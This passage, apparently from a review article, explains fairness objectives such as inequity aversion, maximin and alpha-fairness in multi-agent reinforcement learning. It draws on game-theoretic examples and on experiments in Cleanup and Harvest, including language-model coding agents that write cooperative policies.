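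Willis and colleagues find the same difference between the two games when they measure group welfare by the lowest reward. Under their definition, the prisoner's dilemma is then no longer a social dilemma, because cooperating with a defector lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. Chicken is still a social dilemma, because swerving always raises the minimum and each driver may still gain by not swerving.

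Envy makes an agent harder to exploit. If its envy weight α is above 0.25, the inequity-averse agent prefers a crash to being the only one who swerves. If its guilt weight is also above 0.5, it swerves when its partner swerves, so a selfish partner that moves first should swerve, and both get 3. But if α is above 0.25 and the guilt weight is below 0.5, the agent always drives on. A selfish partner that knows this swerves, and the agent gets 5. In this game, a dislike of inequality can therefore lead an agent to exploit a selfish partner, but two agents with these weights crash.

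### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers the responder 20 out of 100. The maximin responder compares a minimum of 20 with a minimum of 0 and accepts. It would accept an offer of 1 for the same reason. A reward-sharing responder also accepts, since rejection lowers both rewards.

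The inequity-averse responder scores acceptance at 20 − 60α and rejection at 0, so it rejects if α is above one third. Fehr and Schmidt show that, in general, it rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a quarter of the total at α = 0.5, a third at α = 1 and 44% at α = 4, and it approaches but never reaches a half as α grows. The envy weight α therefore sets the minimum share the responder will accept, and a selfish proposer that knows α offers just that share.

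A proposer that doesn't know the responder's α has to guess it. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have no envy, 30% have a weight of 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Even a selfish proposer does best to offer about a third when facing that mixture. Responders without envy receive the same offer, so they benefit from other responders' readiness to reject.

The proposer's objective matters too. A maximin proposer offers half. Under reward sharing with weight w on the partner's reward, each unit the proposer gives away changes its score by 2w − 1. A proposer with w = 0.45 therefore offers nothing, and a responder with the same objective accepts. Yet these two agents would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Reward sharing with a weight below one half makes an agent willing to create value for its partner, but gives it no reason to divide a fixed sum evenly.

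In all three games, whether an agent gives way to a partner that takes more depends on the game's payoffs and on the weight the agent puts on the partner's payoff when it is behind. If giving way leaves the agent with S and the partner with T, and resisting leaves each with P, the agent gives way when that weight is above (P − S)/(T − S). This cutoff is 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma, −0.25 in Chicken and −0.33 for the offer of 20. A maximin agent that is behind has a weight of 0, the same as a selfish agent, so it resists only when that raises its own payoff. Of the three games, this is true only in the prisoner's dilemma.

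An envious agent will give up some of its own reward to punish a partner who is ahead. Rejecting the offer of 20 is a form of punishment, in which the responder loses 20 and the proposer loses 80. According to Fehr and Schmidt, an agent that is behind will give up one unit if the other loses at least (1 + α)/α units. When an agent fires the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest, it loses 1 and the target loses 50, so in a two-player version an envy weight α of just over 0.02 would justify firing if the target was at least 49 ahead. Hughes and colleagues expected envy to help their learning agents in this way, by motivating cooperators to punish defectors. A maximin agent that is behind would never fire, because firing lowers its own reward, which is already the lower of the two. A selfish partner therefore has less reason to fear punishment from a maximin agent than from an envious one.

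Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of these weights in people from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for envy and 0.33 for guilt. An agent with these weights would reject an offer of 20 out of 100, defect on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma and refuse to swerve in Chicken, so copying the averages into a machine would not ensure cooperation. The estimates also varied widely. About 40% of the envy estimates were zero or negative, and envy was larger than guilt in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

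These formulas depend only on the final payoffs. A responder with α = 1 rejects an offer of 20 out of 100 whether the proposer was greedy or had no better division to offer. People seem to take conduct into account as well. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, found that their subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about narrowing gaps. But subjects were less willing to sacrifice for others who were themselves unwilling to sacrifice. An agent built on that pattern would be close to maximin with cooperative partners and would withdraw its concern from the rest. It would therefore have to judge its partner's conduct, and none of the formulas includes such a judgement.

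### What each agent expects of the other

If an agent does best by matching its partner's move but doesn't know its partner's objective, it must estimate how likely the partner is to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin agent cooperates if it puts that probability above 25%. The inequity-averse agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6 needs a probability above 86%, because envy makes being exploited much worse for it than mutual defection, which protects the agent but also makes cooperation hard to start.

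Hashidate studies the same problem for altruists, each of which maximises its own reward plus some multiple of its partner's, and knows only its own multiple. This is reward sharing on a different scale. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q cooperates if its own weight w, on the reward-sharing scale, is above 0.2 + 0.2q. The more it trusts its partner, the more altruistic it must be to cooperate, because helping a cooperator gives up more of its own reward and adds less to its partner's. Hashidate proves that games like this, where greed is at least as strong as fear, have only one symmetric equilibrium.

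If fear is stronger than greed, trust instead makes an agent more willing to cooperate. In Hashidate's example, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −2. An agent then needs a weight of at least a quarter to cooperate with a cooperator, and at least a half to cooperate with a defector. Suppose every agent's weight lies between those two figures, and everyone knows this. The same payoffs and the same levels of altruism can then lead to full cooperation or to none, depending on which the agents all expect.

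The bad equilibrium in this example, full defection, is fragile. By Hashidate's formula, if agents expected a tenth of their partners to cooperate, a seventh would do so. If they expected a seventh, a fifth would, and so on until everyone cooperated. Full defection therefore survives only if nobody expects any cooperation. It is more stable in a second example, with inequity-averse agents, where cooperation collapses if agents expect less than about 39% of their partners to cooperate and otherwise settles at around 86%. But that example allows guilt weights of up to 3. If the weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1 instead, full defection would be the only equilibrium under the same formula.

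Hashidate also argues that an agent may defect if it mistrusts its estimate of its partner's altruism and so plans for a less altruistic partner, even when the estimate was right. This is plausible where fear exceeds greed. In Hashidate's numerical example, however, greed exceeds fear, and the paper's cutoff rule then implies that a pessimistic agent needs less altruism to cooperate.

When partners learn from experience, an agent can change what they expect. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish agent hunts stag only if it is more than 50% sure that its partner will too. Placing a weight of 0.2 on the partner's payoff lowers this threshold to 20%, the same as for a maximin agent, and an agent with a weight above one third hunts stag whatever it expects. Inequity aversion raises the threshold above 50% whenever envy exceeds guilt. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in two-player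 stag hunts, if either agent cares enough about the other's payoff, both settle on stag. In their simulations, one such agent was almost as effective as two. The agent's own principal also gains, so a party that controls only one of the agents can still benefit from making it care about its partner. They warn that this may not carry over to games without the structure of a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates repeatedly shows a selfish partner that defecting earns 5.

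## How are agents trained to maximise the lowest result when one designer controls them all?

A designer who controls every agent can set a maximin objective without anyone's agreement, but still has to find policies that score well on it. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and several of its shortcuts stop working when the goal is to maximise the lowest result.

### Why the minimum is harder to learn than the sum

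To maximise total reward, the designer can add up the agents' rewards at each step and train on that number, because the total is the same whether we add over agents or over steps first. But the lowest result can change depending on whether we take the minimum at each step or after adding up each agent's rewards. Suppose two agents take turns eating, one apple per step for 100 steps. Each ends up with 50 apples, so the lowest result is 50. But at every step one of them gets nothing, so training on the lower of their two rewards at each step would give them a score of 0 throughout and no reason to take turns.

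The best next action can also depend on past rewards. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which one party has already received 10 and the other nothing. The agent can now give them 0 and 10 respectively, or 5 each. Giving 5 each has the higher minimum future reward, but it leaves the parties with totals of 15 and 5, whereas giving 0 and 10 leaves both with 10. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate only future rewards, so they would choose wrongly here. One remedy is to add each party's running total to what the agent observes.

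Maximising the minimum also makes learning harder because only the worst-off agent supplies a learning signal. Many algorithms repeatedly adjust a policy in whichever direction raises the objective fastest. That direction reflects every agent's reward when the objective is the sum, but only the lowest reward when the objective is the minimum. In a group of ten, a change that doubles the harvest of the other nine agents has no effect on the objective. Learning then depends on a noisy estimate of one agent's results, and the signal changes abruptly whenever a different agent becomes the worst off.

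Giving the neglected party a larger fixed weight often leads the agent to neglect another party instead. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) imagine a delivery company whose agent neglects some areas. When the company's engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, the agent starts to neglect other areas.

### The minimum of expected results, or the expected minimum

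A designer can maximise either the lowest expected result, minᵢ E[Rᵢ], or the expected value of the lowest result, E[minᵢ Rᵢ], where Rᵢ is party i's actual result. The earlier coin toss, which gives one of two parties 10 and the other nothing, scores 5 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A guaranteed 4 for each party scores 4 on both, so the designer prefers the coin toss under the first measure and the guaranteed split under the second.

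Most learning methods use the minimum of expected results, as does *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies third parties that agents can let act for them. An agent can raise this minimum by randomising. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) discuss an agent that serves two parties and repeatedly picks one of three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If it always picks the same action, the worse-off party gets at most 1 per step. If it tosses a coin at each step to choose between the first two actions, each party's expected reward is 1.5 per step. Over hundreds of steps, the actual results will also be close to equal.

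Fan and colleagues prefer to apply the welfare function to actual rather than expected results, because a policy that is fair on expected results can still be unfair in every episode. This makes the problem much harder to compute. They prove that, for the Nash product, finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best one is computationally intractable, even in a small world with no randomness. In their proof, the agent hands out indivisible items one at a time. Maximising the expected minimum is also hard in this set-up, because if two parties value every item alike, the best policy has to split the items' values into two groups with totals as close as possible, which is a classic hard problem. Efficient methods exist for maximising the welfare of expected results.

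Fan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each party. At each step, it picks the action that gives the highest welfare, counting both what each party has already received and its estimated future reward. Fan and colleagues prove that these estimates converge, but also that finding the best policy is computationally hard in general.

### Planning for the slowest work cell

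In 2014, Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, gave an early method for a central controller that directs every agent. The controller maximises

V(π) = minᵢ ψᵢ(π) + (ε/n) Σᵢ ψᵢ(π),

where ψᵢ(π) is agent i's expected discounted reward under the joint policy π, n is the number of agents, and ε is a tiny positive number. The minimum settles almost every comparison. The small share of the total matters when two policies have the same minimum, and it stops the controller from passing up gains that would cost nobody anything.

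One way to maximise the lowest expected reward is to solve a linear programme. Its unknowns are how often each combination of state and joint action occurs, and each agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The programme maximises an extra variable z that must not exceed any agent's expected reward, so z ends up equal to the lowest one. The controller must already know how the world responds to every action, and the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of agents.

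The second approach treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an adversary chooses which agent's reward counts.

1. Start with a few policies and a few agents, and solve this small game. The solution is a random mixture of policies for the player, and a probability of choosing each agent for the adversary.
2. Find the policy that does best against the adversary's probabilities. This is an ordinary planning problem, because the probabilities act as fixed weights on the agents' rewards.
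3. Find the agent that does worst under the player's mixture of policies.
4. Add the new policy and the new agent to the game if they help the side that chose them, and repeat until neither side can improve.

Zhang and Shah tested both approaches on a simulated production line, where neighbouring work cells can pass resources to each other. The table gives each cell's expected reward in a problem with four cells and 20 units of resources, rounded to whole numbers.

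| Work cell | No transfers | Highest sum | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 117 | 251 |
| 2 | 198 | 184 | 251 |
| 3 | 216 | 291 | 251 |
| 4 | 235 | 444 | 251 |
| Total | 830 | 1,036 | 1,002 |

Compared with maximising the sum, maximising the minimum more than doubled the lowest result and reduced the total by about 3%. It also made every cell better off than it would have been without transfers. Maximising the sum left the first two cells worse off than they would have been without transfers, so if the cells had belonged to separate owners, the owners of those two would have had reason to refuse. In this factory, even an owner with no interest in fairness might choose to maximise the minimum, because the slowest cell largely determines how fast the whole line runs.

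The linear programme took 22 minutes to solve this problem. The game approach, with some approximations, took 35 seconds but reached a minimum of 240 instead of 251. It also handled a problem with about 50 million combinations of state and action, for which Zhang and Shah report no linear-programme result.

### Weights that change during training

If nobody can write down how the world responds to actions, agents have to learn by trial and error. Zhang and Shah's adversary then takes the form of a set of weights on the parties' rewards. Park and colleagues prove that the best achievable minimum equals the best achievable weighted sum under the least favourable weights. In their three-action example, the best weighted sum is 2.1 per step with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It is lowest with equal weights, at 1.5, which is also the best achievable minimum. An algorithm can therefore improve the policy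 for the current weights, shift weight towards the parties that are doing badly, and repeat.

The right weights alone aren't quite enough, because with equal weights, always choosing the first action also scores 1.5, even though the second party gets nothing. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus for randomness, which leads the agent to mix the first two actions evenly. The delivery company's engineers were in effect adjusting the weights by hand, without the mixing.

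Other welfare functions give every agent some weight, so the learning signal doesn't come from a single agent. The next table shows how much of the signal comes from each of three agents with expected returns of 10, 20 and 40. Each agent's share is proportional to how fast the objective rises as that agent's return rises.

| Objective | Agent with 10 | Agent with 20 | Agent with 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
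| Sum | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Minimum | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Gini shares depend only on rank, so they would not change if the returns were 10, 11 and 12. The alpha-fairness shares would then be nearly equal.

In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) train agents on functions like these when each agent sees only part of the world. Every agent has two neural networks. The first learns to maximise the agent's own reward and recommends an action. The second takes that recommendation into account and learns to maximise the welfare function. They use two networks because an agent has to learn to be both productive and fair, and these aims can conflict. Because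 no agent sees all the rewards, the agents also exchange estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out.

Zimmer and colleagues object that Zhang and Shah's formula may be unfair to every agent except the worst-off. Suppose one agent always gets 1, and the other two can get either 2 and 20 or 10 each. The minimum is 1 in both cases, so the small share of the total in the formula decides, and it favours 2 and 20 because that total is larger. The Gini function in the table favours 10 each, which scores 4.6 against 3.2 for 2 and 20.

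Xu and colleagues use alpha-fairness in a method with a stronger guarantee. Each round of training works as follows.

1. Estimate each agent's expected return Vᵢ from the start of the game, and its advantage Aᵢ, which is how much a joint action raises or lowers that agent's return compared with what the current policies would achieve.
2. Combine the advantages into one number, Σᵢ Aᵢ / (ν + Vᵢ)^α, where ν is a positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero. As an agent's expected return rises, its weight falls.
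3. Update the agents' policies one at a time in random order. Each update allows for the ones before it and can move a policy only a limited distance.

Xu and colleagues prove that the fair objective never falls from one round to the next and that it converges. Any set of policies the process settles on is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which every agent's goal is the group's fair objective, so no agent can raise that objective by changing its policy alone. An agent might still be able to raise its own reward, and the group might still do better if several agents changed their policies together. The proof assumes positive rewards and agents that see the whole state of the game. The neural-network versions only approximate the procedure, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

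In Harvest, these versions collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the total, and distributed them more equally. In Cleanup, the gain in apples was minimal, and an earlier alpha-fair method without the guarantee seemed to do better. Higher values of α mostly led to more equal results, but Xu and colleagues tested only 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Above 1, performance often got much worse during tuning. They attribute this to the weights, which make training depend on the worst learners, so the signal for the whole group becomes erratic if those agents fail to explore. Training on the minimum itself has a more severe form of this problem, which suggests that a designer who wants a high minimum may do better to train on a less extreme objective.

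### Taking turns to clean the river

Gallego had a language model write a program for ten-agent Cleanup instead of using learning signals of this kind. The model revised the program two or three times based on how the agents performed. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6 running as a coding agent, redesigned this process. It could rewrite the first model's instructions, change the feedback, add helper functions and adjust the number of revisions. It kept a change only if the resulting program scored higher on new runs of the game. Gallego ran the redesign process twice for each combination of two program-writing models and two objectives. The objectives were the group's total reward per step and the lowest individual reward over the 1,000-step episode. The table shows the averages.

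| Program writer | Objective | Total per step | Equality | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (original process) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lowest result | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None (original process) | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest result | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

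With Gemini, the lowest result rose from −211 to 290 when the coding agent optimised the minimum instead of the total, and the total fell by only about 1%. The worst-off agent was then not far behind the average of 316.

The difference came from how the programs assigned cleaning. In the best Gemini run for the total, the agents with the lowest identity numbers always cleaned, and more joined them as waste built up. The permanent cleaners lost reward with every shot of the beam while the others ate apples. In the best Gemini run for the minimum, three agents cleaned at any time, and the roles rotated every 50 steps. Each agent therefore spent 300 of the 1,000 steps on cleaning duty and the rest gathering apples in its assigned strip of the orchard.

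All four runs that optimised the minimum contained an explicit fairness mechanism, and none of the four that optimised the total did. Three used rotation. In the fourth, all the agents switched to cleaning when waste passed 22% and went back to eating when it fell below 8%. The coding agent's instructions described both objectives but didn't mention rotation. However, the coding agent wrote the rotation formula into the instructions for the model that produced the program, so that model didn't have to invent it.

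Rotation within an episode is also fairer than the objective required. Gallego averaged each agent's reward over several episodes before taking the minimum, so a program that randomly chose agents at the start of each episode to clean throughout it could in principle have scored just as well.

With Sonnet, the total fell from 3.12 to 2.57, or about 18%, when the coding agent switched to maximising the lowest result. Gallego attributes this drop to Sonnet's difficulty implementing complicated coordination. Even so, the lowest result rose from −196 to 179.

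For comparison, Gallego also used an existing method that improves only the prompt. One run of this method with Sonnet, meant to maximise the lowest result, produced the program mentioned earlier in which everyone cleans and nobody eats. The agents lost about 287 each, so the failure was visible in the maximin score but not in the equality score, which was perfect.

Because one program ran all ten agents, this is coordination rather than cooperation between separate interests. No agent could refuse its cleaning shift, and each could read the full state of the game and the shared clock that set the shifts. If separate owners had supplied the programs, each owner would have been tempted to delete the cleaning shifts from their own program and leave the work to the other nine agents.

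### When does fairness cost output?

In Gathering, where agents collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals, Gallego's coding agent optimised only the total, yet equality was at least 0.94 in every run. The four agents divided the map into territories, and each collected the apples in its own. They all had the same work to do, so an efficient arrangement did not need to leave any of them out. In Cleanup, by contrast, someone has to do work that earns no reward, and an efficient arrangement can leave all of it to the same few agents.

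Equalising agents' results needn't lower their total when some work is unpaid, provided the agents can swap jobs. Suppose two agents share a river and an orchard, and in each period one cleans the river while the other eats apples. If both clean equally well and the eater gets 10 apples, the total is 10 whoever cleans, so taking turns doesn't lower it. Now suppose the second agent is a poor cleaner, and the first gets only 6 apples when the second cleans. The total is highest when the first agent always cleans, which gives it nothing and the second agent 10 apples per period. To equalise their results, the first agent must clean 37.5% of the time, and each then averages 3.75 apples per period. The total falls by 25%, from 10 to 7.5. If the second agent's cleaning yielded only 1 apple, the total would fall by 82%.

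Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, found that training agents only to maximise the team's reward gave unfair results for individual members, and that the size of the trade-off between fairness and total reward depended on the agents' skill. They also compared a strict fairness requirement with a softer one that penalised unfairness during training. The softer version achieved a higher total reward than the strict one and was still fairer than training with neither.

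Distance can have a similar effect to skill. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an agent from 300 recorded random walks through four connected rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different party. When the agent maximised the sum, it favoured the nearest goal. When it maximised the Nash product, it visited all three about equally, and the total fell by about 5%, from 0.086 to 0.082. The drop was small because the other goals were not much harder to reach. If one goal were very distant, an agent that maximised the minimum would have to spend most of its effort reaching it.

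A fairness objective can raise the total when the search for an efficient policy goes badly. Gallego repeated the Cleanup experiment with Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model. Optimising the total gave a total of 0.87 per step, whereas optimising the minimum gave 1.71 and raised the lowest result from −371 to 137. Gallego suggests that the fairness objective pushed the coding agent towards rotation and assigned apples, which happened to help everyone, while the search for a high total got stuck on a poorer design. Each objective had only one run, so luck may explain some of the gap. The best policy for the total can't have a lower total than the best policy for the minimum, so the search for a high total must have stopped short. The small reductions in the total in the other experiments need the same caution, since a weak search for the highest total would make the reduction due to fairness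 look smaller than it is.

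## Does inequity aversion make learning agents cooperate?

Inequity aversion leaves each agent with its own goal and adds penalties for envy and guilt, whereas a designer who controls every agent can give them all one shared goal. In the founding test of whether such agents come to cooperate when each learns separately, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five in the games Cleanup and Harvest. They found that the penalties can lead to cooperation, but that guilt was useful in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

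### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs. As with the minimum, comparing rewards step by step would make agents look unequal whenever they eat at different moments, even if they all end up with the same number of apples. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Agent j's running total at step t is

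eⱼ(t) = γλ·eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is its reward at that step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting that makes old rewards fade faster. Agent i then learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

The best results came with an envy weight α of 5 and a guilt weight β of 0.05. This β is much smaller than the guilt weights in the two-player games, but guilt reduces an agent's reward at every step until its lead fades. A later study, *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. At those values, an apple loses half its weight in six steps, and an agent that is ahead of everyone accumulates about 0.46 in guilt for each apple it eats. If γλ were above 0.95, the guilt would add up to more than the apple was worth.

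The penalty matters for learning because it arrives early. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest may not notice the lack of apples for hundreds of steps, but it pulls ahead of the others at once. Its guilt penalty and its neighbours' envy penalties therefore start immediately, while a fine could still teach it something. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system". The agent can cooperate once it learns that pulling ahead brings an immediate penalty, even if it never connects the apples it takes now with the later shortage.

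Xu and colleagues object that such rewards depend on the past, when rewards in a Markov game should depend only on the current state and actions. Hughes and colleagues largely avoid this problem by letting every agent see everyone's running total of rewards.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents came to rely on two members who steadily cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high. They made little use of fines. But guilty agents had to make up most of the group, because selfish members eat the apples without cleaning. Hughes and colleagues called their guilty agents "quite exploitable" for this reason. They left open whether inequity aversion could evolve among learning agents. Evolutionary theory gives some reason to doubt it. According to *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations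 for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), the theory predicts that selection on individual reward weights does not produce altruism when agents meet at random.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it helped a great deal in Harvest, where one envious agent among five was enough. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, and they learned to leave apples on the trees. The group earned more total reward than selfish agents did, but much less than the apples alone were worth, because each fine reduced the group's reward by the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating grossly inefficient. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it.

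When the researchers delayed the penalties, testing guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, the benefit disappeared in both cases. The agents still received the penalties, so the delay should have changed their long-run incentives very little. This suggests that inequity aversion works largely by making the dilemma easier to learn. The incentives may still matter, though, because the delay may have kept the agents from detecting them.

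In another test, Hughes and colleagues found that the penalties also change what the agents pursue. They put two agents in separate rooms with apples and a button. In one version, the button sent the agent's remaining apples to the other room, so pressing it could only lower the agent's own reward. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones. In another version, the poorer agent could destroy the richer one's apples without gaining anything, and envious agents did so.

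### Why each game needs a different penalty

In Cleanup, an agent that feels guilty about earning more than others can shrink its lead most quickly by cleaning the river, because that grows apples for others to eat. Fining a free-rider penalizes its behavior without showing it what to do instead, so it still has to learn to clean the river on its own.

Harvest requires agents to refrain from taking too many apples. Guilt is a poor guide to when they should, because whether an agent is ahead depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly. But an agent can be fined just as it takes too many.

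Hughes and colleagues add a simple model of the short run, in which a share k of a large group cooperates. Each cooperator gets c and each defector gets a larger payoff, d, so the group's average payoff is d − k(d − c).

- A defector is ahead of the average by k(d − c), so guilt is strongest when most others cooperate. With guilt weight β, defecting is worth d − βk(d − c), which is less than c only if k is above 1/β. At β = 1.25, for example, more than 80% of the group must already be cooperating.
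- A cooperator is behind the average by (1 − k)(d − c), so envy is strongest when few others cooperate. If envy leads to fines that fall mainly on defectors, it makes defection costly when defection is common.

(The β in this model applies to the whole gap at once, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05 above.) On this account, guilt can sustain existing cooperation, and envy can start it. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning in Cleanup produces several cooperators, so there is cooperation for guilt to sustain, while early learning in Harvest produces defectors, whom envious agents can fine.

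The argument about envy depends on agents fining the right targets. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents that fine others will avoid fining each other, for fear of retaliation. That seems plausible when only one or two agents are envious, but less so when all of them are.

### A re-test with newer learners

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents on the same objective with PPO, a more recent and widely used algorithm. They tuned the weights of each objective separately. The table shows average results for five agents that could see the whole map in Cleanup.

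| Objective | Total reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 |
| Own reward plus others' average running total | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion with estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

So the main result for Cleanup holds up, with inequity aversion nearly quadrupling the total. The advantage shrank in larger groups. With three agents, the totals were 820 for inequity-averse agents and 373 for selfish ones, but with seven they were 345 and 313, a difference well within the margin of error. Agents that valued the others' rewards produced more than inequity-averse ones but left at least one agent with nothing.

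Guilt was also a less clear signal than Hughes and colleagues had thought. An agent can shrink its lead either by cleaning or by not eating. With a strong guilt penalty, the agents in the re-test stopped eating, so tuning selected a weak one. Mohamed and colleagues think the running totals cause the problem. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

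The same problem affects agents that take turns. If two agents swap between cleaning and eating every 50 steps, they end up equal, but their running totals, which have a six-step half-life, are far apart for most of the game. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* that reward-reshaping methods often encourage fairness at each moment and neglect fairness over the whole game.

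The last row of the table shows Mohamed and colleagues' own remedy. Each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses the same model to estimate what others receive, so agents don't have to share their rewards. It then adds the future reward it would expect in the other agent's position, so an agent that cleans gets credit for apples still to come. Each of the five agents ended up doing about a fifth of the cleaning and eating about a fifth of the apples. But when each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window, as in the original experiment, the group earned nothing. Adding the expected future reward seems to be responsible, because it also reduced the total from 573 to zero for agents that knew the true rewards.

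The results in Harvest were much worse. Seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish ones. Even if they ate nothing, a score that low takes about 38 hits per episode. The runs varied widely. In some, the agents fired at one another, and in others they almost stopped harvesting. This is consistent with the earlier finding that one envious agent in five can protect the orchard, because here all seven had the same penalties. An agent that is fined falls behind, which gives it a reason to envy the others and fire back. Envy may therefore be useful only when few agents have it, and a designer would have to decide which ones.

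### When agents differ in ability or role

An inequity-averse agent treats a gap in rewards as a sign that someone is defecting. This makes sense only if agents that behave similarly also get similar rewards.

Demir and colleagues tested inequity aversion with unequal agents, in a version of Harvest with ten agents and a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. This looks like a failure of learning, since eating would have narrowed the gap. With the experiment's settings, each apple a high earner ate could give a low earner an envy penalty of about 4.6, compared with the 0.5 it earned for eating an apple itself. These penalties, which the low earner could do little about, probably swamped the rewards it could control. In another version,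 five agents had a wider beam, and inequity aversion increased the difference in results between them and the rest.

Demir and colleagues illustrate the underlying mistake with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. Comparing their sentences makes the defector look like the victim. They propose placing each agent's running total on a scale from its own lowest to highest value so far. On this scale, the defector in the example scores 1 and the cooperator 0.

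They also give agents with more influence larger penalties, and let agents rely on what they can see and what their neighbours pass on. With all three changes, both types of agent took part in the harvest, and the differences in how often they were out of the game largely disappeared. The researchers had to choose the larger penalties by hand. Rescaling also changes the standard of fairness, so that giving a low earner a third as much for the same work counts as fair. That may be reasonable if the agents have different jobs, but not if the lower reward is itself the injustice.

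### Combining altruism with fairness

An inequity-averse agent cares about gaps, and may have no reason to raise everyone's reward once the gaps are small. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combine fairness with concern for the partner's reward. Their paper appeared online in July 2026, but in the format of a 2022 conference and with baselines from that period. For two agents, the objective is

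U = ((1 − w)x^ρ + w·y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where x and y are the agent's own and its partner's future discounted rewards, and w is the weight on the partner. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula. It ranks outcomes like a weighted version of alpha-fairness, running from ordinary reward sharing at ρ = 1 towards the minimum as ρ falls without limit. Because it uses future rewards, a cleaner gets credit for apples that have yet to grow.

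In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. With these parameters, if an agent and its partner each get 10, the agent's score is 10. If the agent gets 20 and its partner gets nothing, its score is only 0.05, so it has little incentive to free-ride.

They trained pairs of agents and compared the objective with three others. In their harder version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time.

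| Objective | Cleanup: total per step | Cleanup: runs in which both cleaned | Harvest: total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Group's average reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

Agents trained on the combined objective earned a higher total reward than agents trained on the group's average reward, even though training on the average optimizes the total directly. Agents trained on the average always ended up with one cleaning and the other eating, and apparently got stuck there. When the beam worked every time, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs under the combined objective and in 3 of 10 under inequity aversion. In Cleanup, making agents more altruistic increased the amount of cleaning, while making them more concerned with fairness spread the work and rewards more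 evenly without increasing the amount of cleaning.

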